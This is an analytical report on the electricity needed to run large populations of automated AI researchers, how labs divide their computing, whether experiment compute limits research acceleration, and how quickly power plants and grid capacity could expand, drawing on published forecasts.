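| Kimi K2.6, short context | 0.3 J | 15 W | 6.7 million |
| Small model, busy server | 0.92 J | 46 W | 2.2 million |
| Larger commercial model, short context | 1.1 J | 55 W | 1.8 million |
| Kimi K2.6, long context | 12 J | 600 W | 167,000 |
| Larger commercial model, long context | 45 J | 2.3 kW | 44,000 |
| Small model, lone coding agent | 58 J | 2.9 kW | 34,000 |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 200. A reasonable middle value seems to be 10 J for a leading model doing long research tasks with a well-run cache.

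### What the formula leaves out

These figures cover the servers but not the cooling, and they assume that the site is always busy. With a PUE of 1.3 and computers that draw 70% of their capacity on average, a 500-watt worker takes up more of the site's power supply:

500 W × 1.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 930 W

Each worker therefore needs nearly a kilowatt, so 100 MW can power about 108,000 workers. If each worker makes four attempts at every problem and keeps the best, it needs 3.7 kilowatts.

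Running faster than 50 tokens a second takes even more power. Dean compares two ways to use 1,000 of the inference chips he expects a leading lab to have in 2027. The chips could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each of the 1,000 copies would run 30 times as fast, but the chips would produce only a fifteenth as many tokens in total because they would generate tokens for fewer copies each time they read the model. If the chips draw the same power either way, each fast copy uses 440 times as much power as a slow one.

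Better hardware reduces the power each copy needs. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than its computing capacity, which grew 2.6 times. Because chips also become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, the same power could run roughly 2.5 times as many copies of the same model after a year. A lab might instead use that gain to run a larger model.

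### How labs divide their computing

Dean's forecast is unusual because it divides up all of a leading lab's computing. The last column multiplies his late-2027 shares by the 10 GW he expects the lab to be using by then.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 | Power in late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% | 2.0 GW |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% | 2.2 GW |
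| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% | 3.5 GW |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 0.6 GW |
| Serving users | 33% | 28% | 13% | 1.3 GW |
| Monitoring the AIs | 2% | 2% | 4% | 0.4 GW |

Experiments would use almost six times as much power as the AI researchers. Dean doesn't expect the lab to spend more than 6% on running them, because it would already have plenty of researchers and too little computing for their experiments.

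Dean calls these shares a best guess, and the one for serving users looks low. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* suggests about 60%. As a rough check, OpenAI's accounts imply that serving users took 0.7 to 0.9 GW. If OpenAI had 1.5 to 2 GW of the roughly 3 GW that it and Anthropic used in 2025, serving users took between 35% and 60% of its computing, compared with Dean's figure of 30% for that year.

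Labs publish too little to determine how much power a large population of automated AI researchers would need. METR, an independent evaluator, had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing between safety and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached any conclusions, according to Globaia.

A lab can quickly change how it divides its chips, at least within its research. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to them fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. Taking chips away from customers would be harder because the lab would lose revenue.

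### Published estimates of the AI workforce

Dean projects that by late 2027 the leading lab will run 600,000 copies of its AI researcher, each producing 430 tokens a second, about 30 times human speed. Together they would use 0.6 GW, which is 1 kW per copy, or 2.3 J per token. This energy figure is optimistic for copies running that fast. It assumes a specialized chip and a model shrunk to a fifth of its earlier size without losing ability.

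In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware could run about 7 million digital workers, counting only tasks that AI could already do. A second method, based on the number of calculations a human brain performs, gave 100,000. At a total power of 1.5 gigawatts, each worker would need 0.2 kilowatts by the first method and 15 kilowatts by the second.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated the world's supply of AI chips from the memory that manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027, since memory limits how many of these chips the industry can make. Those chips could run 33 to 171 million copies of the best models at once, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Running 168 hours a week, the copies would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro,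 a cheaper open model.

Dean expected the world's AI data centers to need 62 GW by the end of 2027. His figure for 2025 was 15 GW, half of what Epoch AI later estimated, so the 2027 total could be closer to 120 GW. If the total is between 62 and 120 GW, each of Li and Bye's agents would need 0.35 to 3.6 kilowatts with the best models and 30 to 60 watts with DeepSeek. These results are close to those from the formula, although the methods share some assumptions about how fast chips can serve a model.

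Inference Magazine objects that the same chips can't run millions of AI researchers and train the next model at the same time. This is a fair criticism of estimates that assign every chip to agents, but it matters much less for Dean's estimate, which assigns them 6% of the chips.

Today's labs already have enough power for a workforce on this scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is nearly $40 billion a year, which pays for 3.3 to 4.7 GW at $8.5–12 billion per gigawatt-year. If a lab with 4 GW used 5% of it for AI researchers, it could run 200,000 of them at a kilowatt each. Together they would work as many hours as 840,000 people, and each would think roughly four times as fast as a person.

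A lab with 4 GW could also nearly power the workforce described in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*. Its "superhuman coder" standard requires a company to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, at 30 times human speed, on 5% of its computing. A lab with 2,000 researchers, a number chosen for illustration, would need 60,000 agents, each writing about 400 tokens a second. At 10 J per token, they would need 240 MW, compared with the 200 MW available from 5% of 4 GW. The main obstacle to having such a workforce would therefore be developing a model good enough to do the work, rather than supplying the power.

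### Whether experiments hold the researchers back

AI researchers, human or automated, test most of their ideas by training and running models. If the lab with 4 GW uses 6% of its computing for experiments, that is 240 MW, or 120 kilowatts for each of its 2,000 human researchers. Giving the same amount to 200,000 AI researchers would take:

200,000 × 120 kW = 24 GW

That is six times the lab's whole power supply. In Dean's scenario, each AI researcher gets far less, about 5.8 kilowatts, despite thinking much faster than a person. The dispute is over how much the AI researchers could achieve with so little power.

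Economists describe this kind of problem with a formula in which two inputs can partly replace each other. Let R be the amount of research labor and C the computing for experiments, both relative to today. Giving them equal weight:

pace of progress = (½ × R^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, progress has a ceiling unless both inputs grow. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets ρ at −0.2 and finds that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about thirtyfold. With ρ at zero, the formula becomes the square root of R × C, and there is no ceiling. Computing stays at today's level throughout the table.

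| Research labor, relative to today | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 times | 1.9 times | 2.0 times |
| 100 times | 6 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 million times | 24 times | 1,000 times |
| Unlimited | 32 times | Unlimited |

Forethought presents the argument for a ceiling and then argues against it. One reason to doubt the argument is that the formula treats the computing needed for an experiment as fixed. Good researchers can choose more informative experiments, run them on smaller models and find bugs before wasting a week of computing. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. However, some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers still have to test them on large models.

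*Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up to its AI 2027 scenario, predicts a fast acceleration but still treats computing power as a limit. It estimates that a thousandfold increase in research talent, with every AI as productive as the best human, would speed up progress by a factor of only 25. That lies between the table's two values for 1,000 times the labor. Dean's forecast had a multiplier of 50 for the quarter in which AIs reach that level. *Why America Wins* also says that energy won't be a big obstacle in 2027 or 2028.

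Even a thirtyfold acceleration would fit a year's progress into less than two weeks. Whether the acceleration could continue depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that progress speeds up if each increase in research effort brings a more than proportional increase in results, and otherwise slows down. Forethought has modeled this feedback loop with computing held constant, so better software is the only source of extra research labor and the lab needs no new power. But if computing for experiments is a serious limit, holding it constant leaves out the main thing that would slow the lab down.

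Trammell (2026) describes a limit that more electricity wouldn't remove in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A second factory can double the number of cars made, but a second research team adds no new discovery if it only repeats the first team's. A million AI researchers would have to divide their work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results. If they couldn't, the lab would do better with fewer, faster copies, each using more power.

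### What the 2026 evidence adds

By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its human researchers worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, including the cost of the input text. At that rate and 10 J per token, the median researcher's agents draw 1.2 kW on average. If all 2,000 researchers in the earlier example used $7,000 a day, their agents would need only 27 MW.

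OpenAI's researchers also ran a record number of experiments per person in August. OpenAI says its computing capacity had grown significantly too, so the record does not by itself show that agents get around the computing limit. The company calls computing a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with research probably caused most of the speedup. Globaia points out that this is a subjective estimate for one lab, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

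If 3.1 days of agent work were as good as 3.1 days of human work, OpenAI's research labor would be 4.1 times what its staff provide alone. This would speed up progress 1.9 times with a strict computing limit and 2.0 times without a ceiling (first row of the table). METR's estimate for Anthropic is consistent with either value, although the comparison mixes two companies and surely overstates how good the agents are. The two sides of the dispute make almost the same prediction at today's level of automation, so the acceleration seen in 2026 can't show which side is right. Their predictions should differ clearly once research labor has grown a hundredfold or more.

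Automated AI researchers don't exist yet. In October, Owen and Bye of Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, found no consensus on how quickly AI research would be automated.

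### How far a lab could go on its present power

Suppose the models become good enough for the lab with 4 GW to increase its research labor a thousandfold. With ρ at −0.2 and no additional computing for experiments, its research goes 10 times as fast. If the lab also stops serving customers and uses those chips for experiments, Dean's shares for 2026 imply that experiments go from 6% of its computing to 34%. Research then goes about 40 times as fast as it did originally, without a new power plant, but the lab loses most of its revenue.

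The lab would gain less if it already uses more than 6% for experiments. If the true share is 30%, taking over the customers' 28% would not quite double that share, and the pace would rise only from 10 to about 17 times. A lab with enough money could also expand for a while by outbidding other users to rent chips in existing data centers, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

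After that, the lab would need new power. Increasing computing for experiments another tenfold from the 34% share would raise the pace from 40 to almost 200 times. With today's chips, the experiments alone would need about 13.6 GW, several times what the whole lab uses now.

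## Whether AI could speed up the building of power plants

A lab that needed another 13.6 GW for its experiments could use some of its AI systems to design power plants, write permit applications and run grid studies much faster than people do. The time saved would depend on how much of a plant's schedule is desk work and whether other steps are under way at the same time.

### How long each stage takes

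A gas plant now takes 6 to 10 years from concept to operation, according to *Natural Gas Generators*, a textbook chapter on supplying large loads. The durations below are the chapter's figures for a combined-cycle plant. The last column is a judgment about what software alone could do.

| Stage | Typical time | What AI could shorten without robots |
|---|---|---|
| Design and studies, including the gas connection | Months to years | Most of the engineering, less of the land deals |
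| Permits | 3–12 months | Drafting and modeling, but not public comment periods |
| Waiting for a turbine | About 5 years | Very little |
| Construction | 18–36 months | Scheduling mistakes and rework |
| Testing | 2–4 months | Some of the documentation |

The stages overlap, because a developer can work on permits while it waits for the turbine. Waiting five years for the turbine and then building and testing the plant takes 80 to 100 months, which is most of the total. The construction figure matches current projects. Cook (2026) reports in *Oglethorpe Power Appoints Kiewit as EPC Partner for Monroe County Plant* that Oglethorpe Power's 1,425 MW plant in Georgia should start operating in 2029. Turbomachinery International (2026) reports that crews were due on site in the second quarter of 2026, so the work will take at least two and a half years.

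A permit doesn't guarantee that anyone will build the plant. In January 2026 Calpine revived a 500 MW gas project in West Virginia that regulators had first permitted in 2014, according to ENR's *After a Decade on Ice, $1B Gas-Fired Power Plant Returns*. Rising demand for electricity brought the project back.

A large nuclear reactor takes more than ten years to license and build, according to Gorgian in *Delivering the Energy Transition*, a summary of research at EPRI, an institute that electric utilities fund. Licensing takes up a substantial part of that time, although a May 2025 executive order told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Construction usually takes longer than licensing. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first of two new reactors took just over ten years from first concrete to commercial operation in July 2023.

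Long transmission lines, by contrast, often take about ten years in the United States, though construction may take only two or three of those. Planning for SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, began in 2006, but construction didn't start until 2023. Much of the delay came from disputes over the route, including one with the military about a missile range. An AI system could propose alternative routes quickly, but the agencies and landowners would still have to agree on one.

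Solar plants are somewhere in between. Gorgian gives 2 to 4 years for development and 1 to 2 years for construction. If AI made development ten times as fast, the total would fall from 3–6 years to about 1.2–2.4 years. But Gorgian says grid connection and local approval are what usually delay solar projects, and faster drafting would only partly speed up either.

### How much faster desk work would save

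The effect of speeding up one part of a project follows a simple rule:

total time = fixed time + compressible time ÷ speed-up

Take a 72-month gas project with 18 months of desk work that AI can compress, and suppose AI makes that work ten times as fast:

54 + 18 ÷ 10 = 55.8 months

The developer saves about 16 months, or 22%. Even instant desk work would save only 18 months, so a lab could gain only about two more months by making the AI faster.

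To see what happens if robots also speed up construction, suppose the other 54 months consist of 27 months of waiting for equipment after the design is finished, 24 of construction and 3 of testing. A 27-month wait is short for a large turbine today, but a developer might get one that soon by buying another customer's delivery slot.

| What gets faster | Desk work | Waiting | Construction | Testing | Total months |
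|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 27 | 24 | 3 | 72 |
| Desk work, 10 times | 1.8 | 27 | 24 | 3 | 55.8 |
| Also construction, 2 times | 1.8 | 27 | 12 | 3 | 43.8 |
| Also construction, 4 times | 1.8 | 27 | 6 | 3 | 37.8 |
| Also equipment supply, 3 times | 1.8 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 19.8 |

Machines that work 168 hours a week instead of 40 would speed up construction roughly fourfold, provided that materials always arrived on time. Longer working hours would not shorten every step, however. Concrete, for example, needs about four weeks to reach its design strength.

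The table assumes that the developer orders the turbine only after finishing the desk work, but many buyers reserve one first. If the developer reserves a turbine on the first day and it arrives 45 months later, the plant still takes 72 months. The desk work then happens during the wait, so doing it ten times as fast saves no time.

Desk work matters more for the engines and small turbines that AI developers have turned to. The engines at OpenAI's Shackelford County site were nearly ready to run within a year of being ordered, so the air permit could easily be the slowest stage at a site like that.

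Parts of the permit process have minimum times, though. According to Holbrook and colleagues, a plant that needs major-source review usually has to supply a year of air-quality monitoring data, and the public gets at least 30 days to comment. An AI system could model the pollution in hours, but collecting the measurements would still take a year unless a nearby monitoring station had already recorded them. The Clean Air Act gives regulators up to a year to decide once an application is complete. AI could help them decide sooner if they were willing to rely on it.

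Opponents of a power plant can also use AI. Project Jupiter's first applications drew thousands of public comments, and a regulator has to deal with objections no matter how quickly they were written. If AI makes it easy to find errors in a 2,000-page application, some permits may take longer.

### What AI has done so far

Most of the news about AI and power plants consists of announcements. In April 2025 PJM and Google announced that they would combine PJM's planning databases and build tools to help process power plants' applications to connect to the grid. In July Idaho National Laboratory, the US government's main nuclear research site, and Microsoft announced a system that assembles the engineering and safety reports for a reactor license. People then check the reports. The same month Westinghouse, which designed the reactors at Vogtle, said that it and Google had used AI to generate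 work packages, the detailed instructions for construction crews. None of these announcements included a measured reduction in the time it takes to license a reactor, build one or connect a plant to the grid.

The best result so far has come from grid studies. In August 2025 David Rosner, then FERC's chairman, told grid operators that one of them had used an automation platform to repeat a large study of proposed power plants. The software took 10 days and got largely similar results to the manual study, which had taken nearly two years.

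Cutting almost two years from a five-year connection process would be a big improvement, but the real saving is probably smaller, because the software repeated a study whose inputs people had already settled. In a live study, developers withdraw, change their plans and argue about costs, and the engineers have to wait for them. Faster studies also wouldn't help the many proposed plants in PJM that have already finished theirs.

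Robots on construction sites have started with the most repetitive jobs. AES, an American power company, said in 2024 that its robot Maximo could install solar panels in as little as half the usual time. That would shorten the 1 to 2 years of solar construction by less than half, because crews also have to prepare the ground, drive piles and connect the panels.

### Record builds and what made them possible

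Fast projects from before AI show how quickly people can build when other obstacles are removed, and roughly how much time AI could save if it were able to remove them.

| Project | Time | What was ready or waived |
|---|---|---|
| Rabigh gas plant, Saudi Arabia, 1,179 MW | 14 months from contract to the first turbine firing, July 2025 | Early agreement among the parties and approval in stages |
| Qurayyah gas plant, Saudi Arabia, 4 GW | 39 months of construction, to March 2015 | Six power blocks of the same design |
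| Zhangzhou 1 reactor, China | 61 months from first concrete to the grid, November 2024 | A standard design, a state-owned builder and experienced suppliers |
| Changji–Guquan power line, China, 3,300 km | About 3 years of construction, to the end of 2018 | A national plan and a state-owned grid company |
| Floating gas terminal at Wilhelmshaven, Germany | 194 days to build the jetty in 2022 | A leased ship, an existing port facility and a law that waived the environmental assessment |
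| B Reactor at Hanford, Washington State | About a year to the first chain reaction, September 1944 | Land the government had seized, wartime priority for materials and no licensing |

Power Magazine's *Speed as Strategy* credits the pace at Rabigh to early planning and step-by-step approvals, which let work begin before every detail was final. The first turbine connected to the grid four days after it fired. It must also have reached the site within 14 months of the contract, and a developer ordering a large turbine today can't count on delivery that quickly.

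Qurayyah shows that a larger project needn't take longer. Power Magazine reports that the owner doubled the plant from about 2 GW to 4 GW without changing the schedule. Crews can work on several identical blocks at once, so an AI developer with enough equipment and workers might build 4 GW in little more time than 2 GW. Still, Qurayyah's first block took about two years to commission. If two years is close to the limit for human crews on a combined-cycle plant, better planning could save 6 to 12 months on a slow project and very little on a well-run one.

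Germany's terminal is the clearest case of a government removing obstacles. After Russia cut its gas deliveries, parliament passed a law in May 2022 that shortened comment periods and exempted floating terminals from environmental impact assessments. Within months, contractors had also built a 26 km pipeline to the gas network. Transwestern's pipeline to Project Jupiter is only slightly longer, but it had no approved route more than six months after the company applied. However, Germany didn't have to build the most complicated part of the terminal, the ship that turns liquefied gas back into vapor, because it had been in service since 2018.

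Hanford's B Reactor is weaker evidence because it made plutonium, generated no electricity and had nothing like a modern reactor's safety systems. Its builders also had tens of thousands of workers and could requisition what they needed from the rest of the economy, whereas a private AI developer has to outbid other buyers for materials.

China builds quickly even without an emergency. It added about 315 GW of solar panels in 2025. Solar panels in China average roughly 13% of their rated output, so these produce about 41 GW, more than all the world's AI chips needed at the end of that year. Developers connected about 93 GW in May 2025 because a less generous pricing rule was due to take effect in June. They already had the sites, panels and workers, so the deadline mostly led them to finish work sooner, and installations fell sharply the next month.

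China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its generation has been growing more than ten times as fast, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. The government can also direct new plants to the places where AI companies want them. Chinese reactors still take about five years to build, even though permits and financing are rarely the problem there, so AI that only did paperwork would hardly shorten that time.

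### Who would do the building

Workers may be harder to get than permits. Holbrook and colleagues forecast that American data center construction will be short 288,000 workers in 2027. Electricians do about 30% of the work on these sites. If they also make up 30% of the shortage, about 86,000 of the missing workers will be electricians, which is more than a tenth of the 800,000 electricians in the country. OpenAI's Abilene site alone had more than 5,000 workers.

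Building a power plant takes fewer workers than building the data center it supplies. Large combined-cycle plants peak at about half a construction worker per megawatt, according to Holbrook and colleagues. The 1,875 MW Guernsey plant in Ohio, for example, had close to 1,000 workers. Oglethorpe expects 1,200 for its smaller plant in Georgia, so the ratio may be too low for current projects.

Combined-cycle plants are difficult to staff because they need unusual skills. The United States has only 10,200 boilermakers, who assemble the pressurized parts that use heat from the turbine's exhaust to make steam. If boilermakers made up a fifth of the peak crew, and each project needed as many workers per gigawatt as Guernsey, building 20 GW at once would take about 2,000 of them, or a fifth of the trade. Most of the others are busy with existing plants and refineries. About 800 people a year leave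 the occupation and have to be replaced, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the occupation to shrink.

Installing piston engines doesn't require boilermakers, but it does require electricians, who are also needed to build the data center that the plant will power. Installing fuel cells doesn't require boilermakers or many of the other scarce trades, which gives developers another reason to choose them despite their higher price.

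Prefabrication can replace some of the missing workers sooner than robots can. Using a model of data centers, not power plants, Holbrook and colleagues estimate that if a factory does the mechanical and electrical work in advance, the site needs about 63% less labor overall and about 85% fewer hours from licensed electricians. Part of that work moves to the factory instead of disappearing, but a factory can run in shifts, train people for one task and hire in places that have spare workers. Prefabrication would probably save less labor at a combined-cycle plant, because crews have to weld and inspect much of the high-pressure piping on site.

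*Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that labor will be less of a constraint, at least for the next few years, because the country has 8 million construction workers and AI companies can offer very high pay. That seems right for general construction but less convincing for boilermakers, whose training takes years.

### Robots that build power plants and more robots

If AI could do all the physical work, the shortage of workers would end. In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that AI would first direct human workers, then run factories staffed by robots. Those factories would make more robots, more factories and the power plants to run them. Today, extra machines are of limited use without extra people to operate them. If factories could make their own robot workers, they could use their output to expand, and growth would compound in what the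 paper calls an "industrial explosion".

Davidson and Hadshar expect this robot economy to double in about a year at first, and then faster as its technology improves. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure from government tables that record what 402 American industries buy from each other. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assumed no new technology except AI and robots that can do human work. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks:

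$30,000 ÷ ($30 × 24 hours) ≈ 42 days

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that has already reorganized around making machines. Today's economy has too few machine-tool factories and too many shops and offices, so the first doubling would take longer. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder calculates how long American utilities would take to increase their output after full automation.

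| Assumptions | Time to double | Time to quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| Factories keep today's hours, no construction delays | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Factories run around the clock, no construction delays | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Around the clock, half-year construction delay, half of output reinvested | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |

Electricity grows more slowly than machinery or metals because it is already a large industry and its plants need a lot of equipment. The half-year delay is optimistic, since a combined-cycle plant now takes 18 to 36 months to build. Binder defends it in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* by citing Tesla's Shanghai factory, which was built in 168 days. He thinks robot crews could finish large structures in three to six months. But a car factory is much simpler than a power plant, and Tesla had strong support from the city government.

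A single AI developer wouldn't have to wait for national output to double. American power plants produce about 500 GW on average, so doubling that in 4.3 years would add 500 GW. A developer adding 10 GW a year would need 43 GW in that time, less than a tenth of the increase. But the developer would face more competition for equipment at the start of the boom. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and construction before the new factories deliver anything.

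How fast the growth could eventually become depends on the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy that went into making it. A power source can't double faster than about 0.69 times its payback time, even if everything else is free. With current technology, Binder puts the payback time of solar power at 1.6 years in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, which gives:

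0.69 × 1.6 years ≈ 1.1 years

Fossil fuels have a much shorter payback time, but burning them at that scale would do enormous damage to the climate. Binder thinks the amount of solar equipment could eventually double in weeks if it were designed to last one year instead of 25. That design needs almost unlimited robot labor and thin solar cells that nobody makes at scale, so the estimate is of little use for forecasting 2030. Nuclear plants do badly in this analysis because each one is large and slow to build.

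A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, wrote that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the calculation starts on the day AI can do every job, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. Robots today can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but these tasks are much easier than welding a steam pipe that has to pass an X-ray inspection.

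Another objection is that some input will run short. A commenter on Part 1 argued that advanced chips might be the hardest thing to double, because their supply chain is complex. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but admitted to not having studied the problem in detail. Binder is more confident about tasks that robots can't do. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it over, and production could grow twentyfold before running out of workers. For power plants, this works only if freed workers, such as accountants, can learn trades such as boilermaking in time.

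Regulation could also slow the growth or prevent it. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weighed nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found explosive growth plausible but high confidence in it unwarranted. On regulation, Binder argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, so if one state or country refused the robots, another would accept them and get rich.

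That answer works better for the world economy than for a single AI developer, which needs power where its chips are. xAI could avoid Memphis's regulators by putting its turbines just across the state line. If the nearest willing government were on another continent, a developer would have to move its data centers there too.

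## Is electricity the tightest limit? The competing estimates

AI could remove only part of the delay in building power plants. How much that matters depends on whether electricity holds AI developers back more than anything else does. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls it the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. In December 2025 Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI took the opposite view in an essay titled *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*

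### Two earlier forecasts

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI looked at four possible limits on the size of training runs: power, chips, data and unavoidable delays in the calculations. The number of calculations in the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year. By 2030 a run would need 5,000 times as many as Meta's Llama 3.1 model, which trained on a cluster drawing 27 MW. Epoch AI expected better chips to cut the power needed by a factor of 4, simpler arithmetic by a factor of 2 and longer runs by a factor of 3:

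27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch AI then estimated how much power one company could get. If US data centers grew from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and other uses took 60 GW, AI would have 30 GW. The leading company might control a third of that and devote 80% of its share to a single training run, or about 8 GW, with a range of 2 to 45 GW. Chip supply would allow a run more than four times the size of the one projected for 2030, so Epoch AI concluded that power would probably run short before chips.

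AI's power supply has since grown much faster than forecast. The forecast implied growth of 47% a year from 3 GW at the end of 2023, reaching about 6.5 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated 30 GW worldwide for that date. If half of that was in the United States, the country had about 15 GW, more than twice the forecast, although Epoch AI's estimate assumes every chip runs at full power.

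EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, forecast the power of the largest training runs from three trends. Calculations per run were growing 4.2 times a year, and the paper expected energy efficiency to improve by 33–52% a year and runs to get 10–20% longer. With values near the middle of those ranges, power grows by:

4.2 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6 times a year

The largest training runs drew 100–150 MW in 2025. EPRI expected them to reach 1–2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. Epoch AI gave a range of 4–16 GW for 2030 but warned that it hadn't modeled whether anyone could supply that much.

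So far, the size of the largest sites is consistent with this forecast. The record size has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year, and New Carlisle already has enough power for a 1 GW run, though outsiders don't know how much of the site any one run uses. The forecast for the whole country started too low. It put US AI capacity at 5 GW in August 2025, about a third of what Epoch AI's later estimate implies for the end of that year.

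### The case that the grid is running out

CSIS, a policy institute in Washington, bases its argument on firm capacity, meaning capacity that can be relied on when demand peaks. The United States has added 172 GW of generating capacity since 2010, for a total of 1,318 GW, but much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which may not be available at those times. CSIS applied PJM's ratings to the whole country. Under these ratings, 95% of a nuclear plant's capacity is firm, compared with 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. Replacing 1 GW of coal with 1 GW of solar therefore loses 0.71 GW of firm capacity. By this measure, national firm capacity has stagnated or even fallen since 2010. CSIS concludes that there is effectively no spare capacity nationally, so each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of firm capacity in the same region.

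CSIS considers chips a secondary problem because the big cloud companies can't power all the chips they already have. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged that some of the company's chips were sitting idle for lack of power, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI needs a smarter energy grid* (2026). Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the American AI industry would need 50 GW by 2028.

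The most detailed model is from June 2026. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis tracked 40,000 American generating units and forecast when each new one would start running. They then calculated headroom, the firm capacity left over for new customers:

headroom = firm capacity − peak demand − required reserves

They expect barely 15 GW of firm capacity to be added each year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. Headroom was already close to zero and turns negative by 2027. Each new large load then cuts into the reserves that a region keeps for emergencies, though this doesn't mean immediate blackouts. Reserves have already been squeezed in PJM, which fell about 6.5 GW short of its target for 2027/28 and slightly further short for the year after.

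The 15 GW also has to supply new factories and all other customers. A developer adding 5 GW of IT power a year would need 6.5 GW at a PUE of 1.3, or 43% of the country's new firm capacity.

The Niskanen Center's *The Arithmetic of Availability* is more optimistic. It counts 118 GW of new capacity that could be available at peak times by 2030, which would be enough if demand grows slowly. Of that, 37 GW would come from gas and nuclear plants, 26 GW from wind and solar, and 55 GW from batteries and hybrid plants.

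Nearly half of Niskanen's total depends on storage, which SemiAnalysis values much less. A four-hour battery helps with shortages of up to four hours. Once a region has enough of these batteries, the remaining risk is longer shortages, so another four-hour battery adds little firm capacity. SemiAnalysis thinks most American grids have already reached that point.

### How much power AI will need

Forecasts of demand differ even more than those of supply. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* forecasts that the United States will need 75–100 GW of new capacity by the early 2030s. It argues that building the power plants and pipelines is technically feasible, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory.

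| Forecast | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | All US AI data centers by 2030 | 30 GW |
| CSIS, 2025 | US data centers under development that could open by 2030 | Over 80 GW |
| Anthropic, 2025 | US AI industry by 2028 | 50 GW |
| EPRI, August 2025 | All US AI data centers by 2030 | Over 50 GW |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, June 2026 | New US data centers in a single year | 21 GW in 2026, 84 GW in 2030 |
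| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | All US AI data centers by 2030, if trends continue | 100 GW |

SemiAnalysis expects almost as much new capacity in 2030 alone as Ostrovsky's trend gives for the whole American AI industry. If SemiAnalysis is right, the grid's 15–20 GW a year would cover at most a quarter of the power new data centers need that year.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects far less. Its November 2026 outlook, as described in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, projects that the world's data centers will use 1,000 TWh in 2030, with AI causing about three quarters of the increase. They used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to Enlit World. The growth in AI's average draw is then:

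(1,000 − 485) TWh × ¾ ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 44 GW

If data centers draw 70% of their capacity on average, that is 63 GW of new AI capacity worldwide over five years, or less than 13 GW a year. The firm capacity that the American grid adds could supply half of that, though other customers would also need some of it.

The IEA's projection looks low. Adding 63 GW to the 30 GW at the end of 2025 would triple AI capacity in five years, while Ostrovsky reports that data centers' power requirements have been roughly doubling every year. But the IEA expects slow grid connections and equipment shortages to hold back growth, so its projection may leave out some of the demand that SemiAnalysis counts because nobody can supply it.

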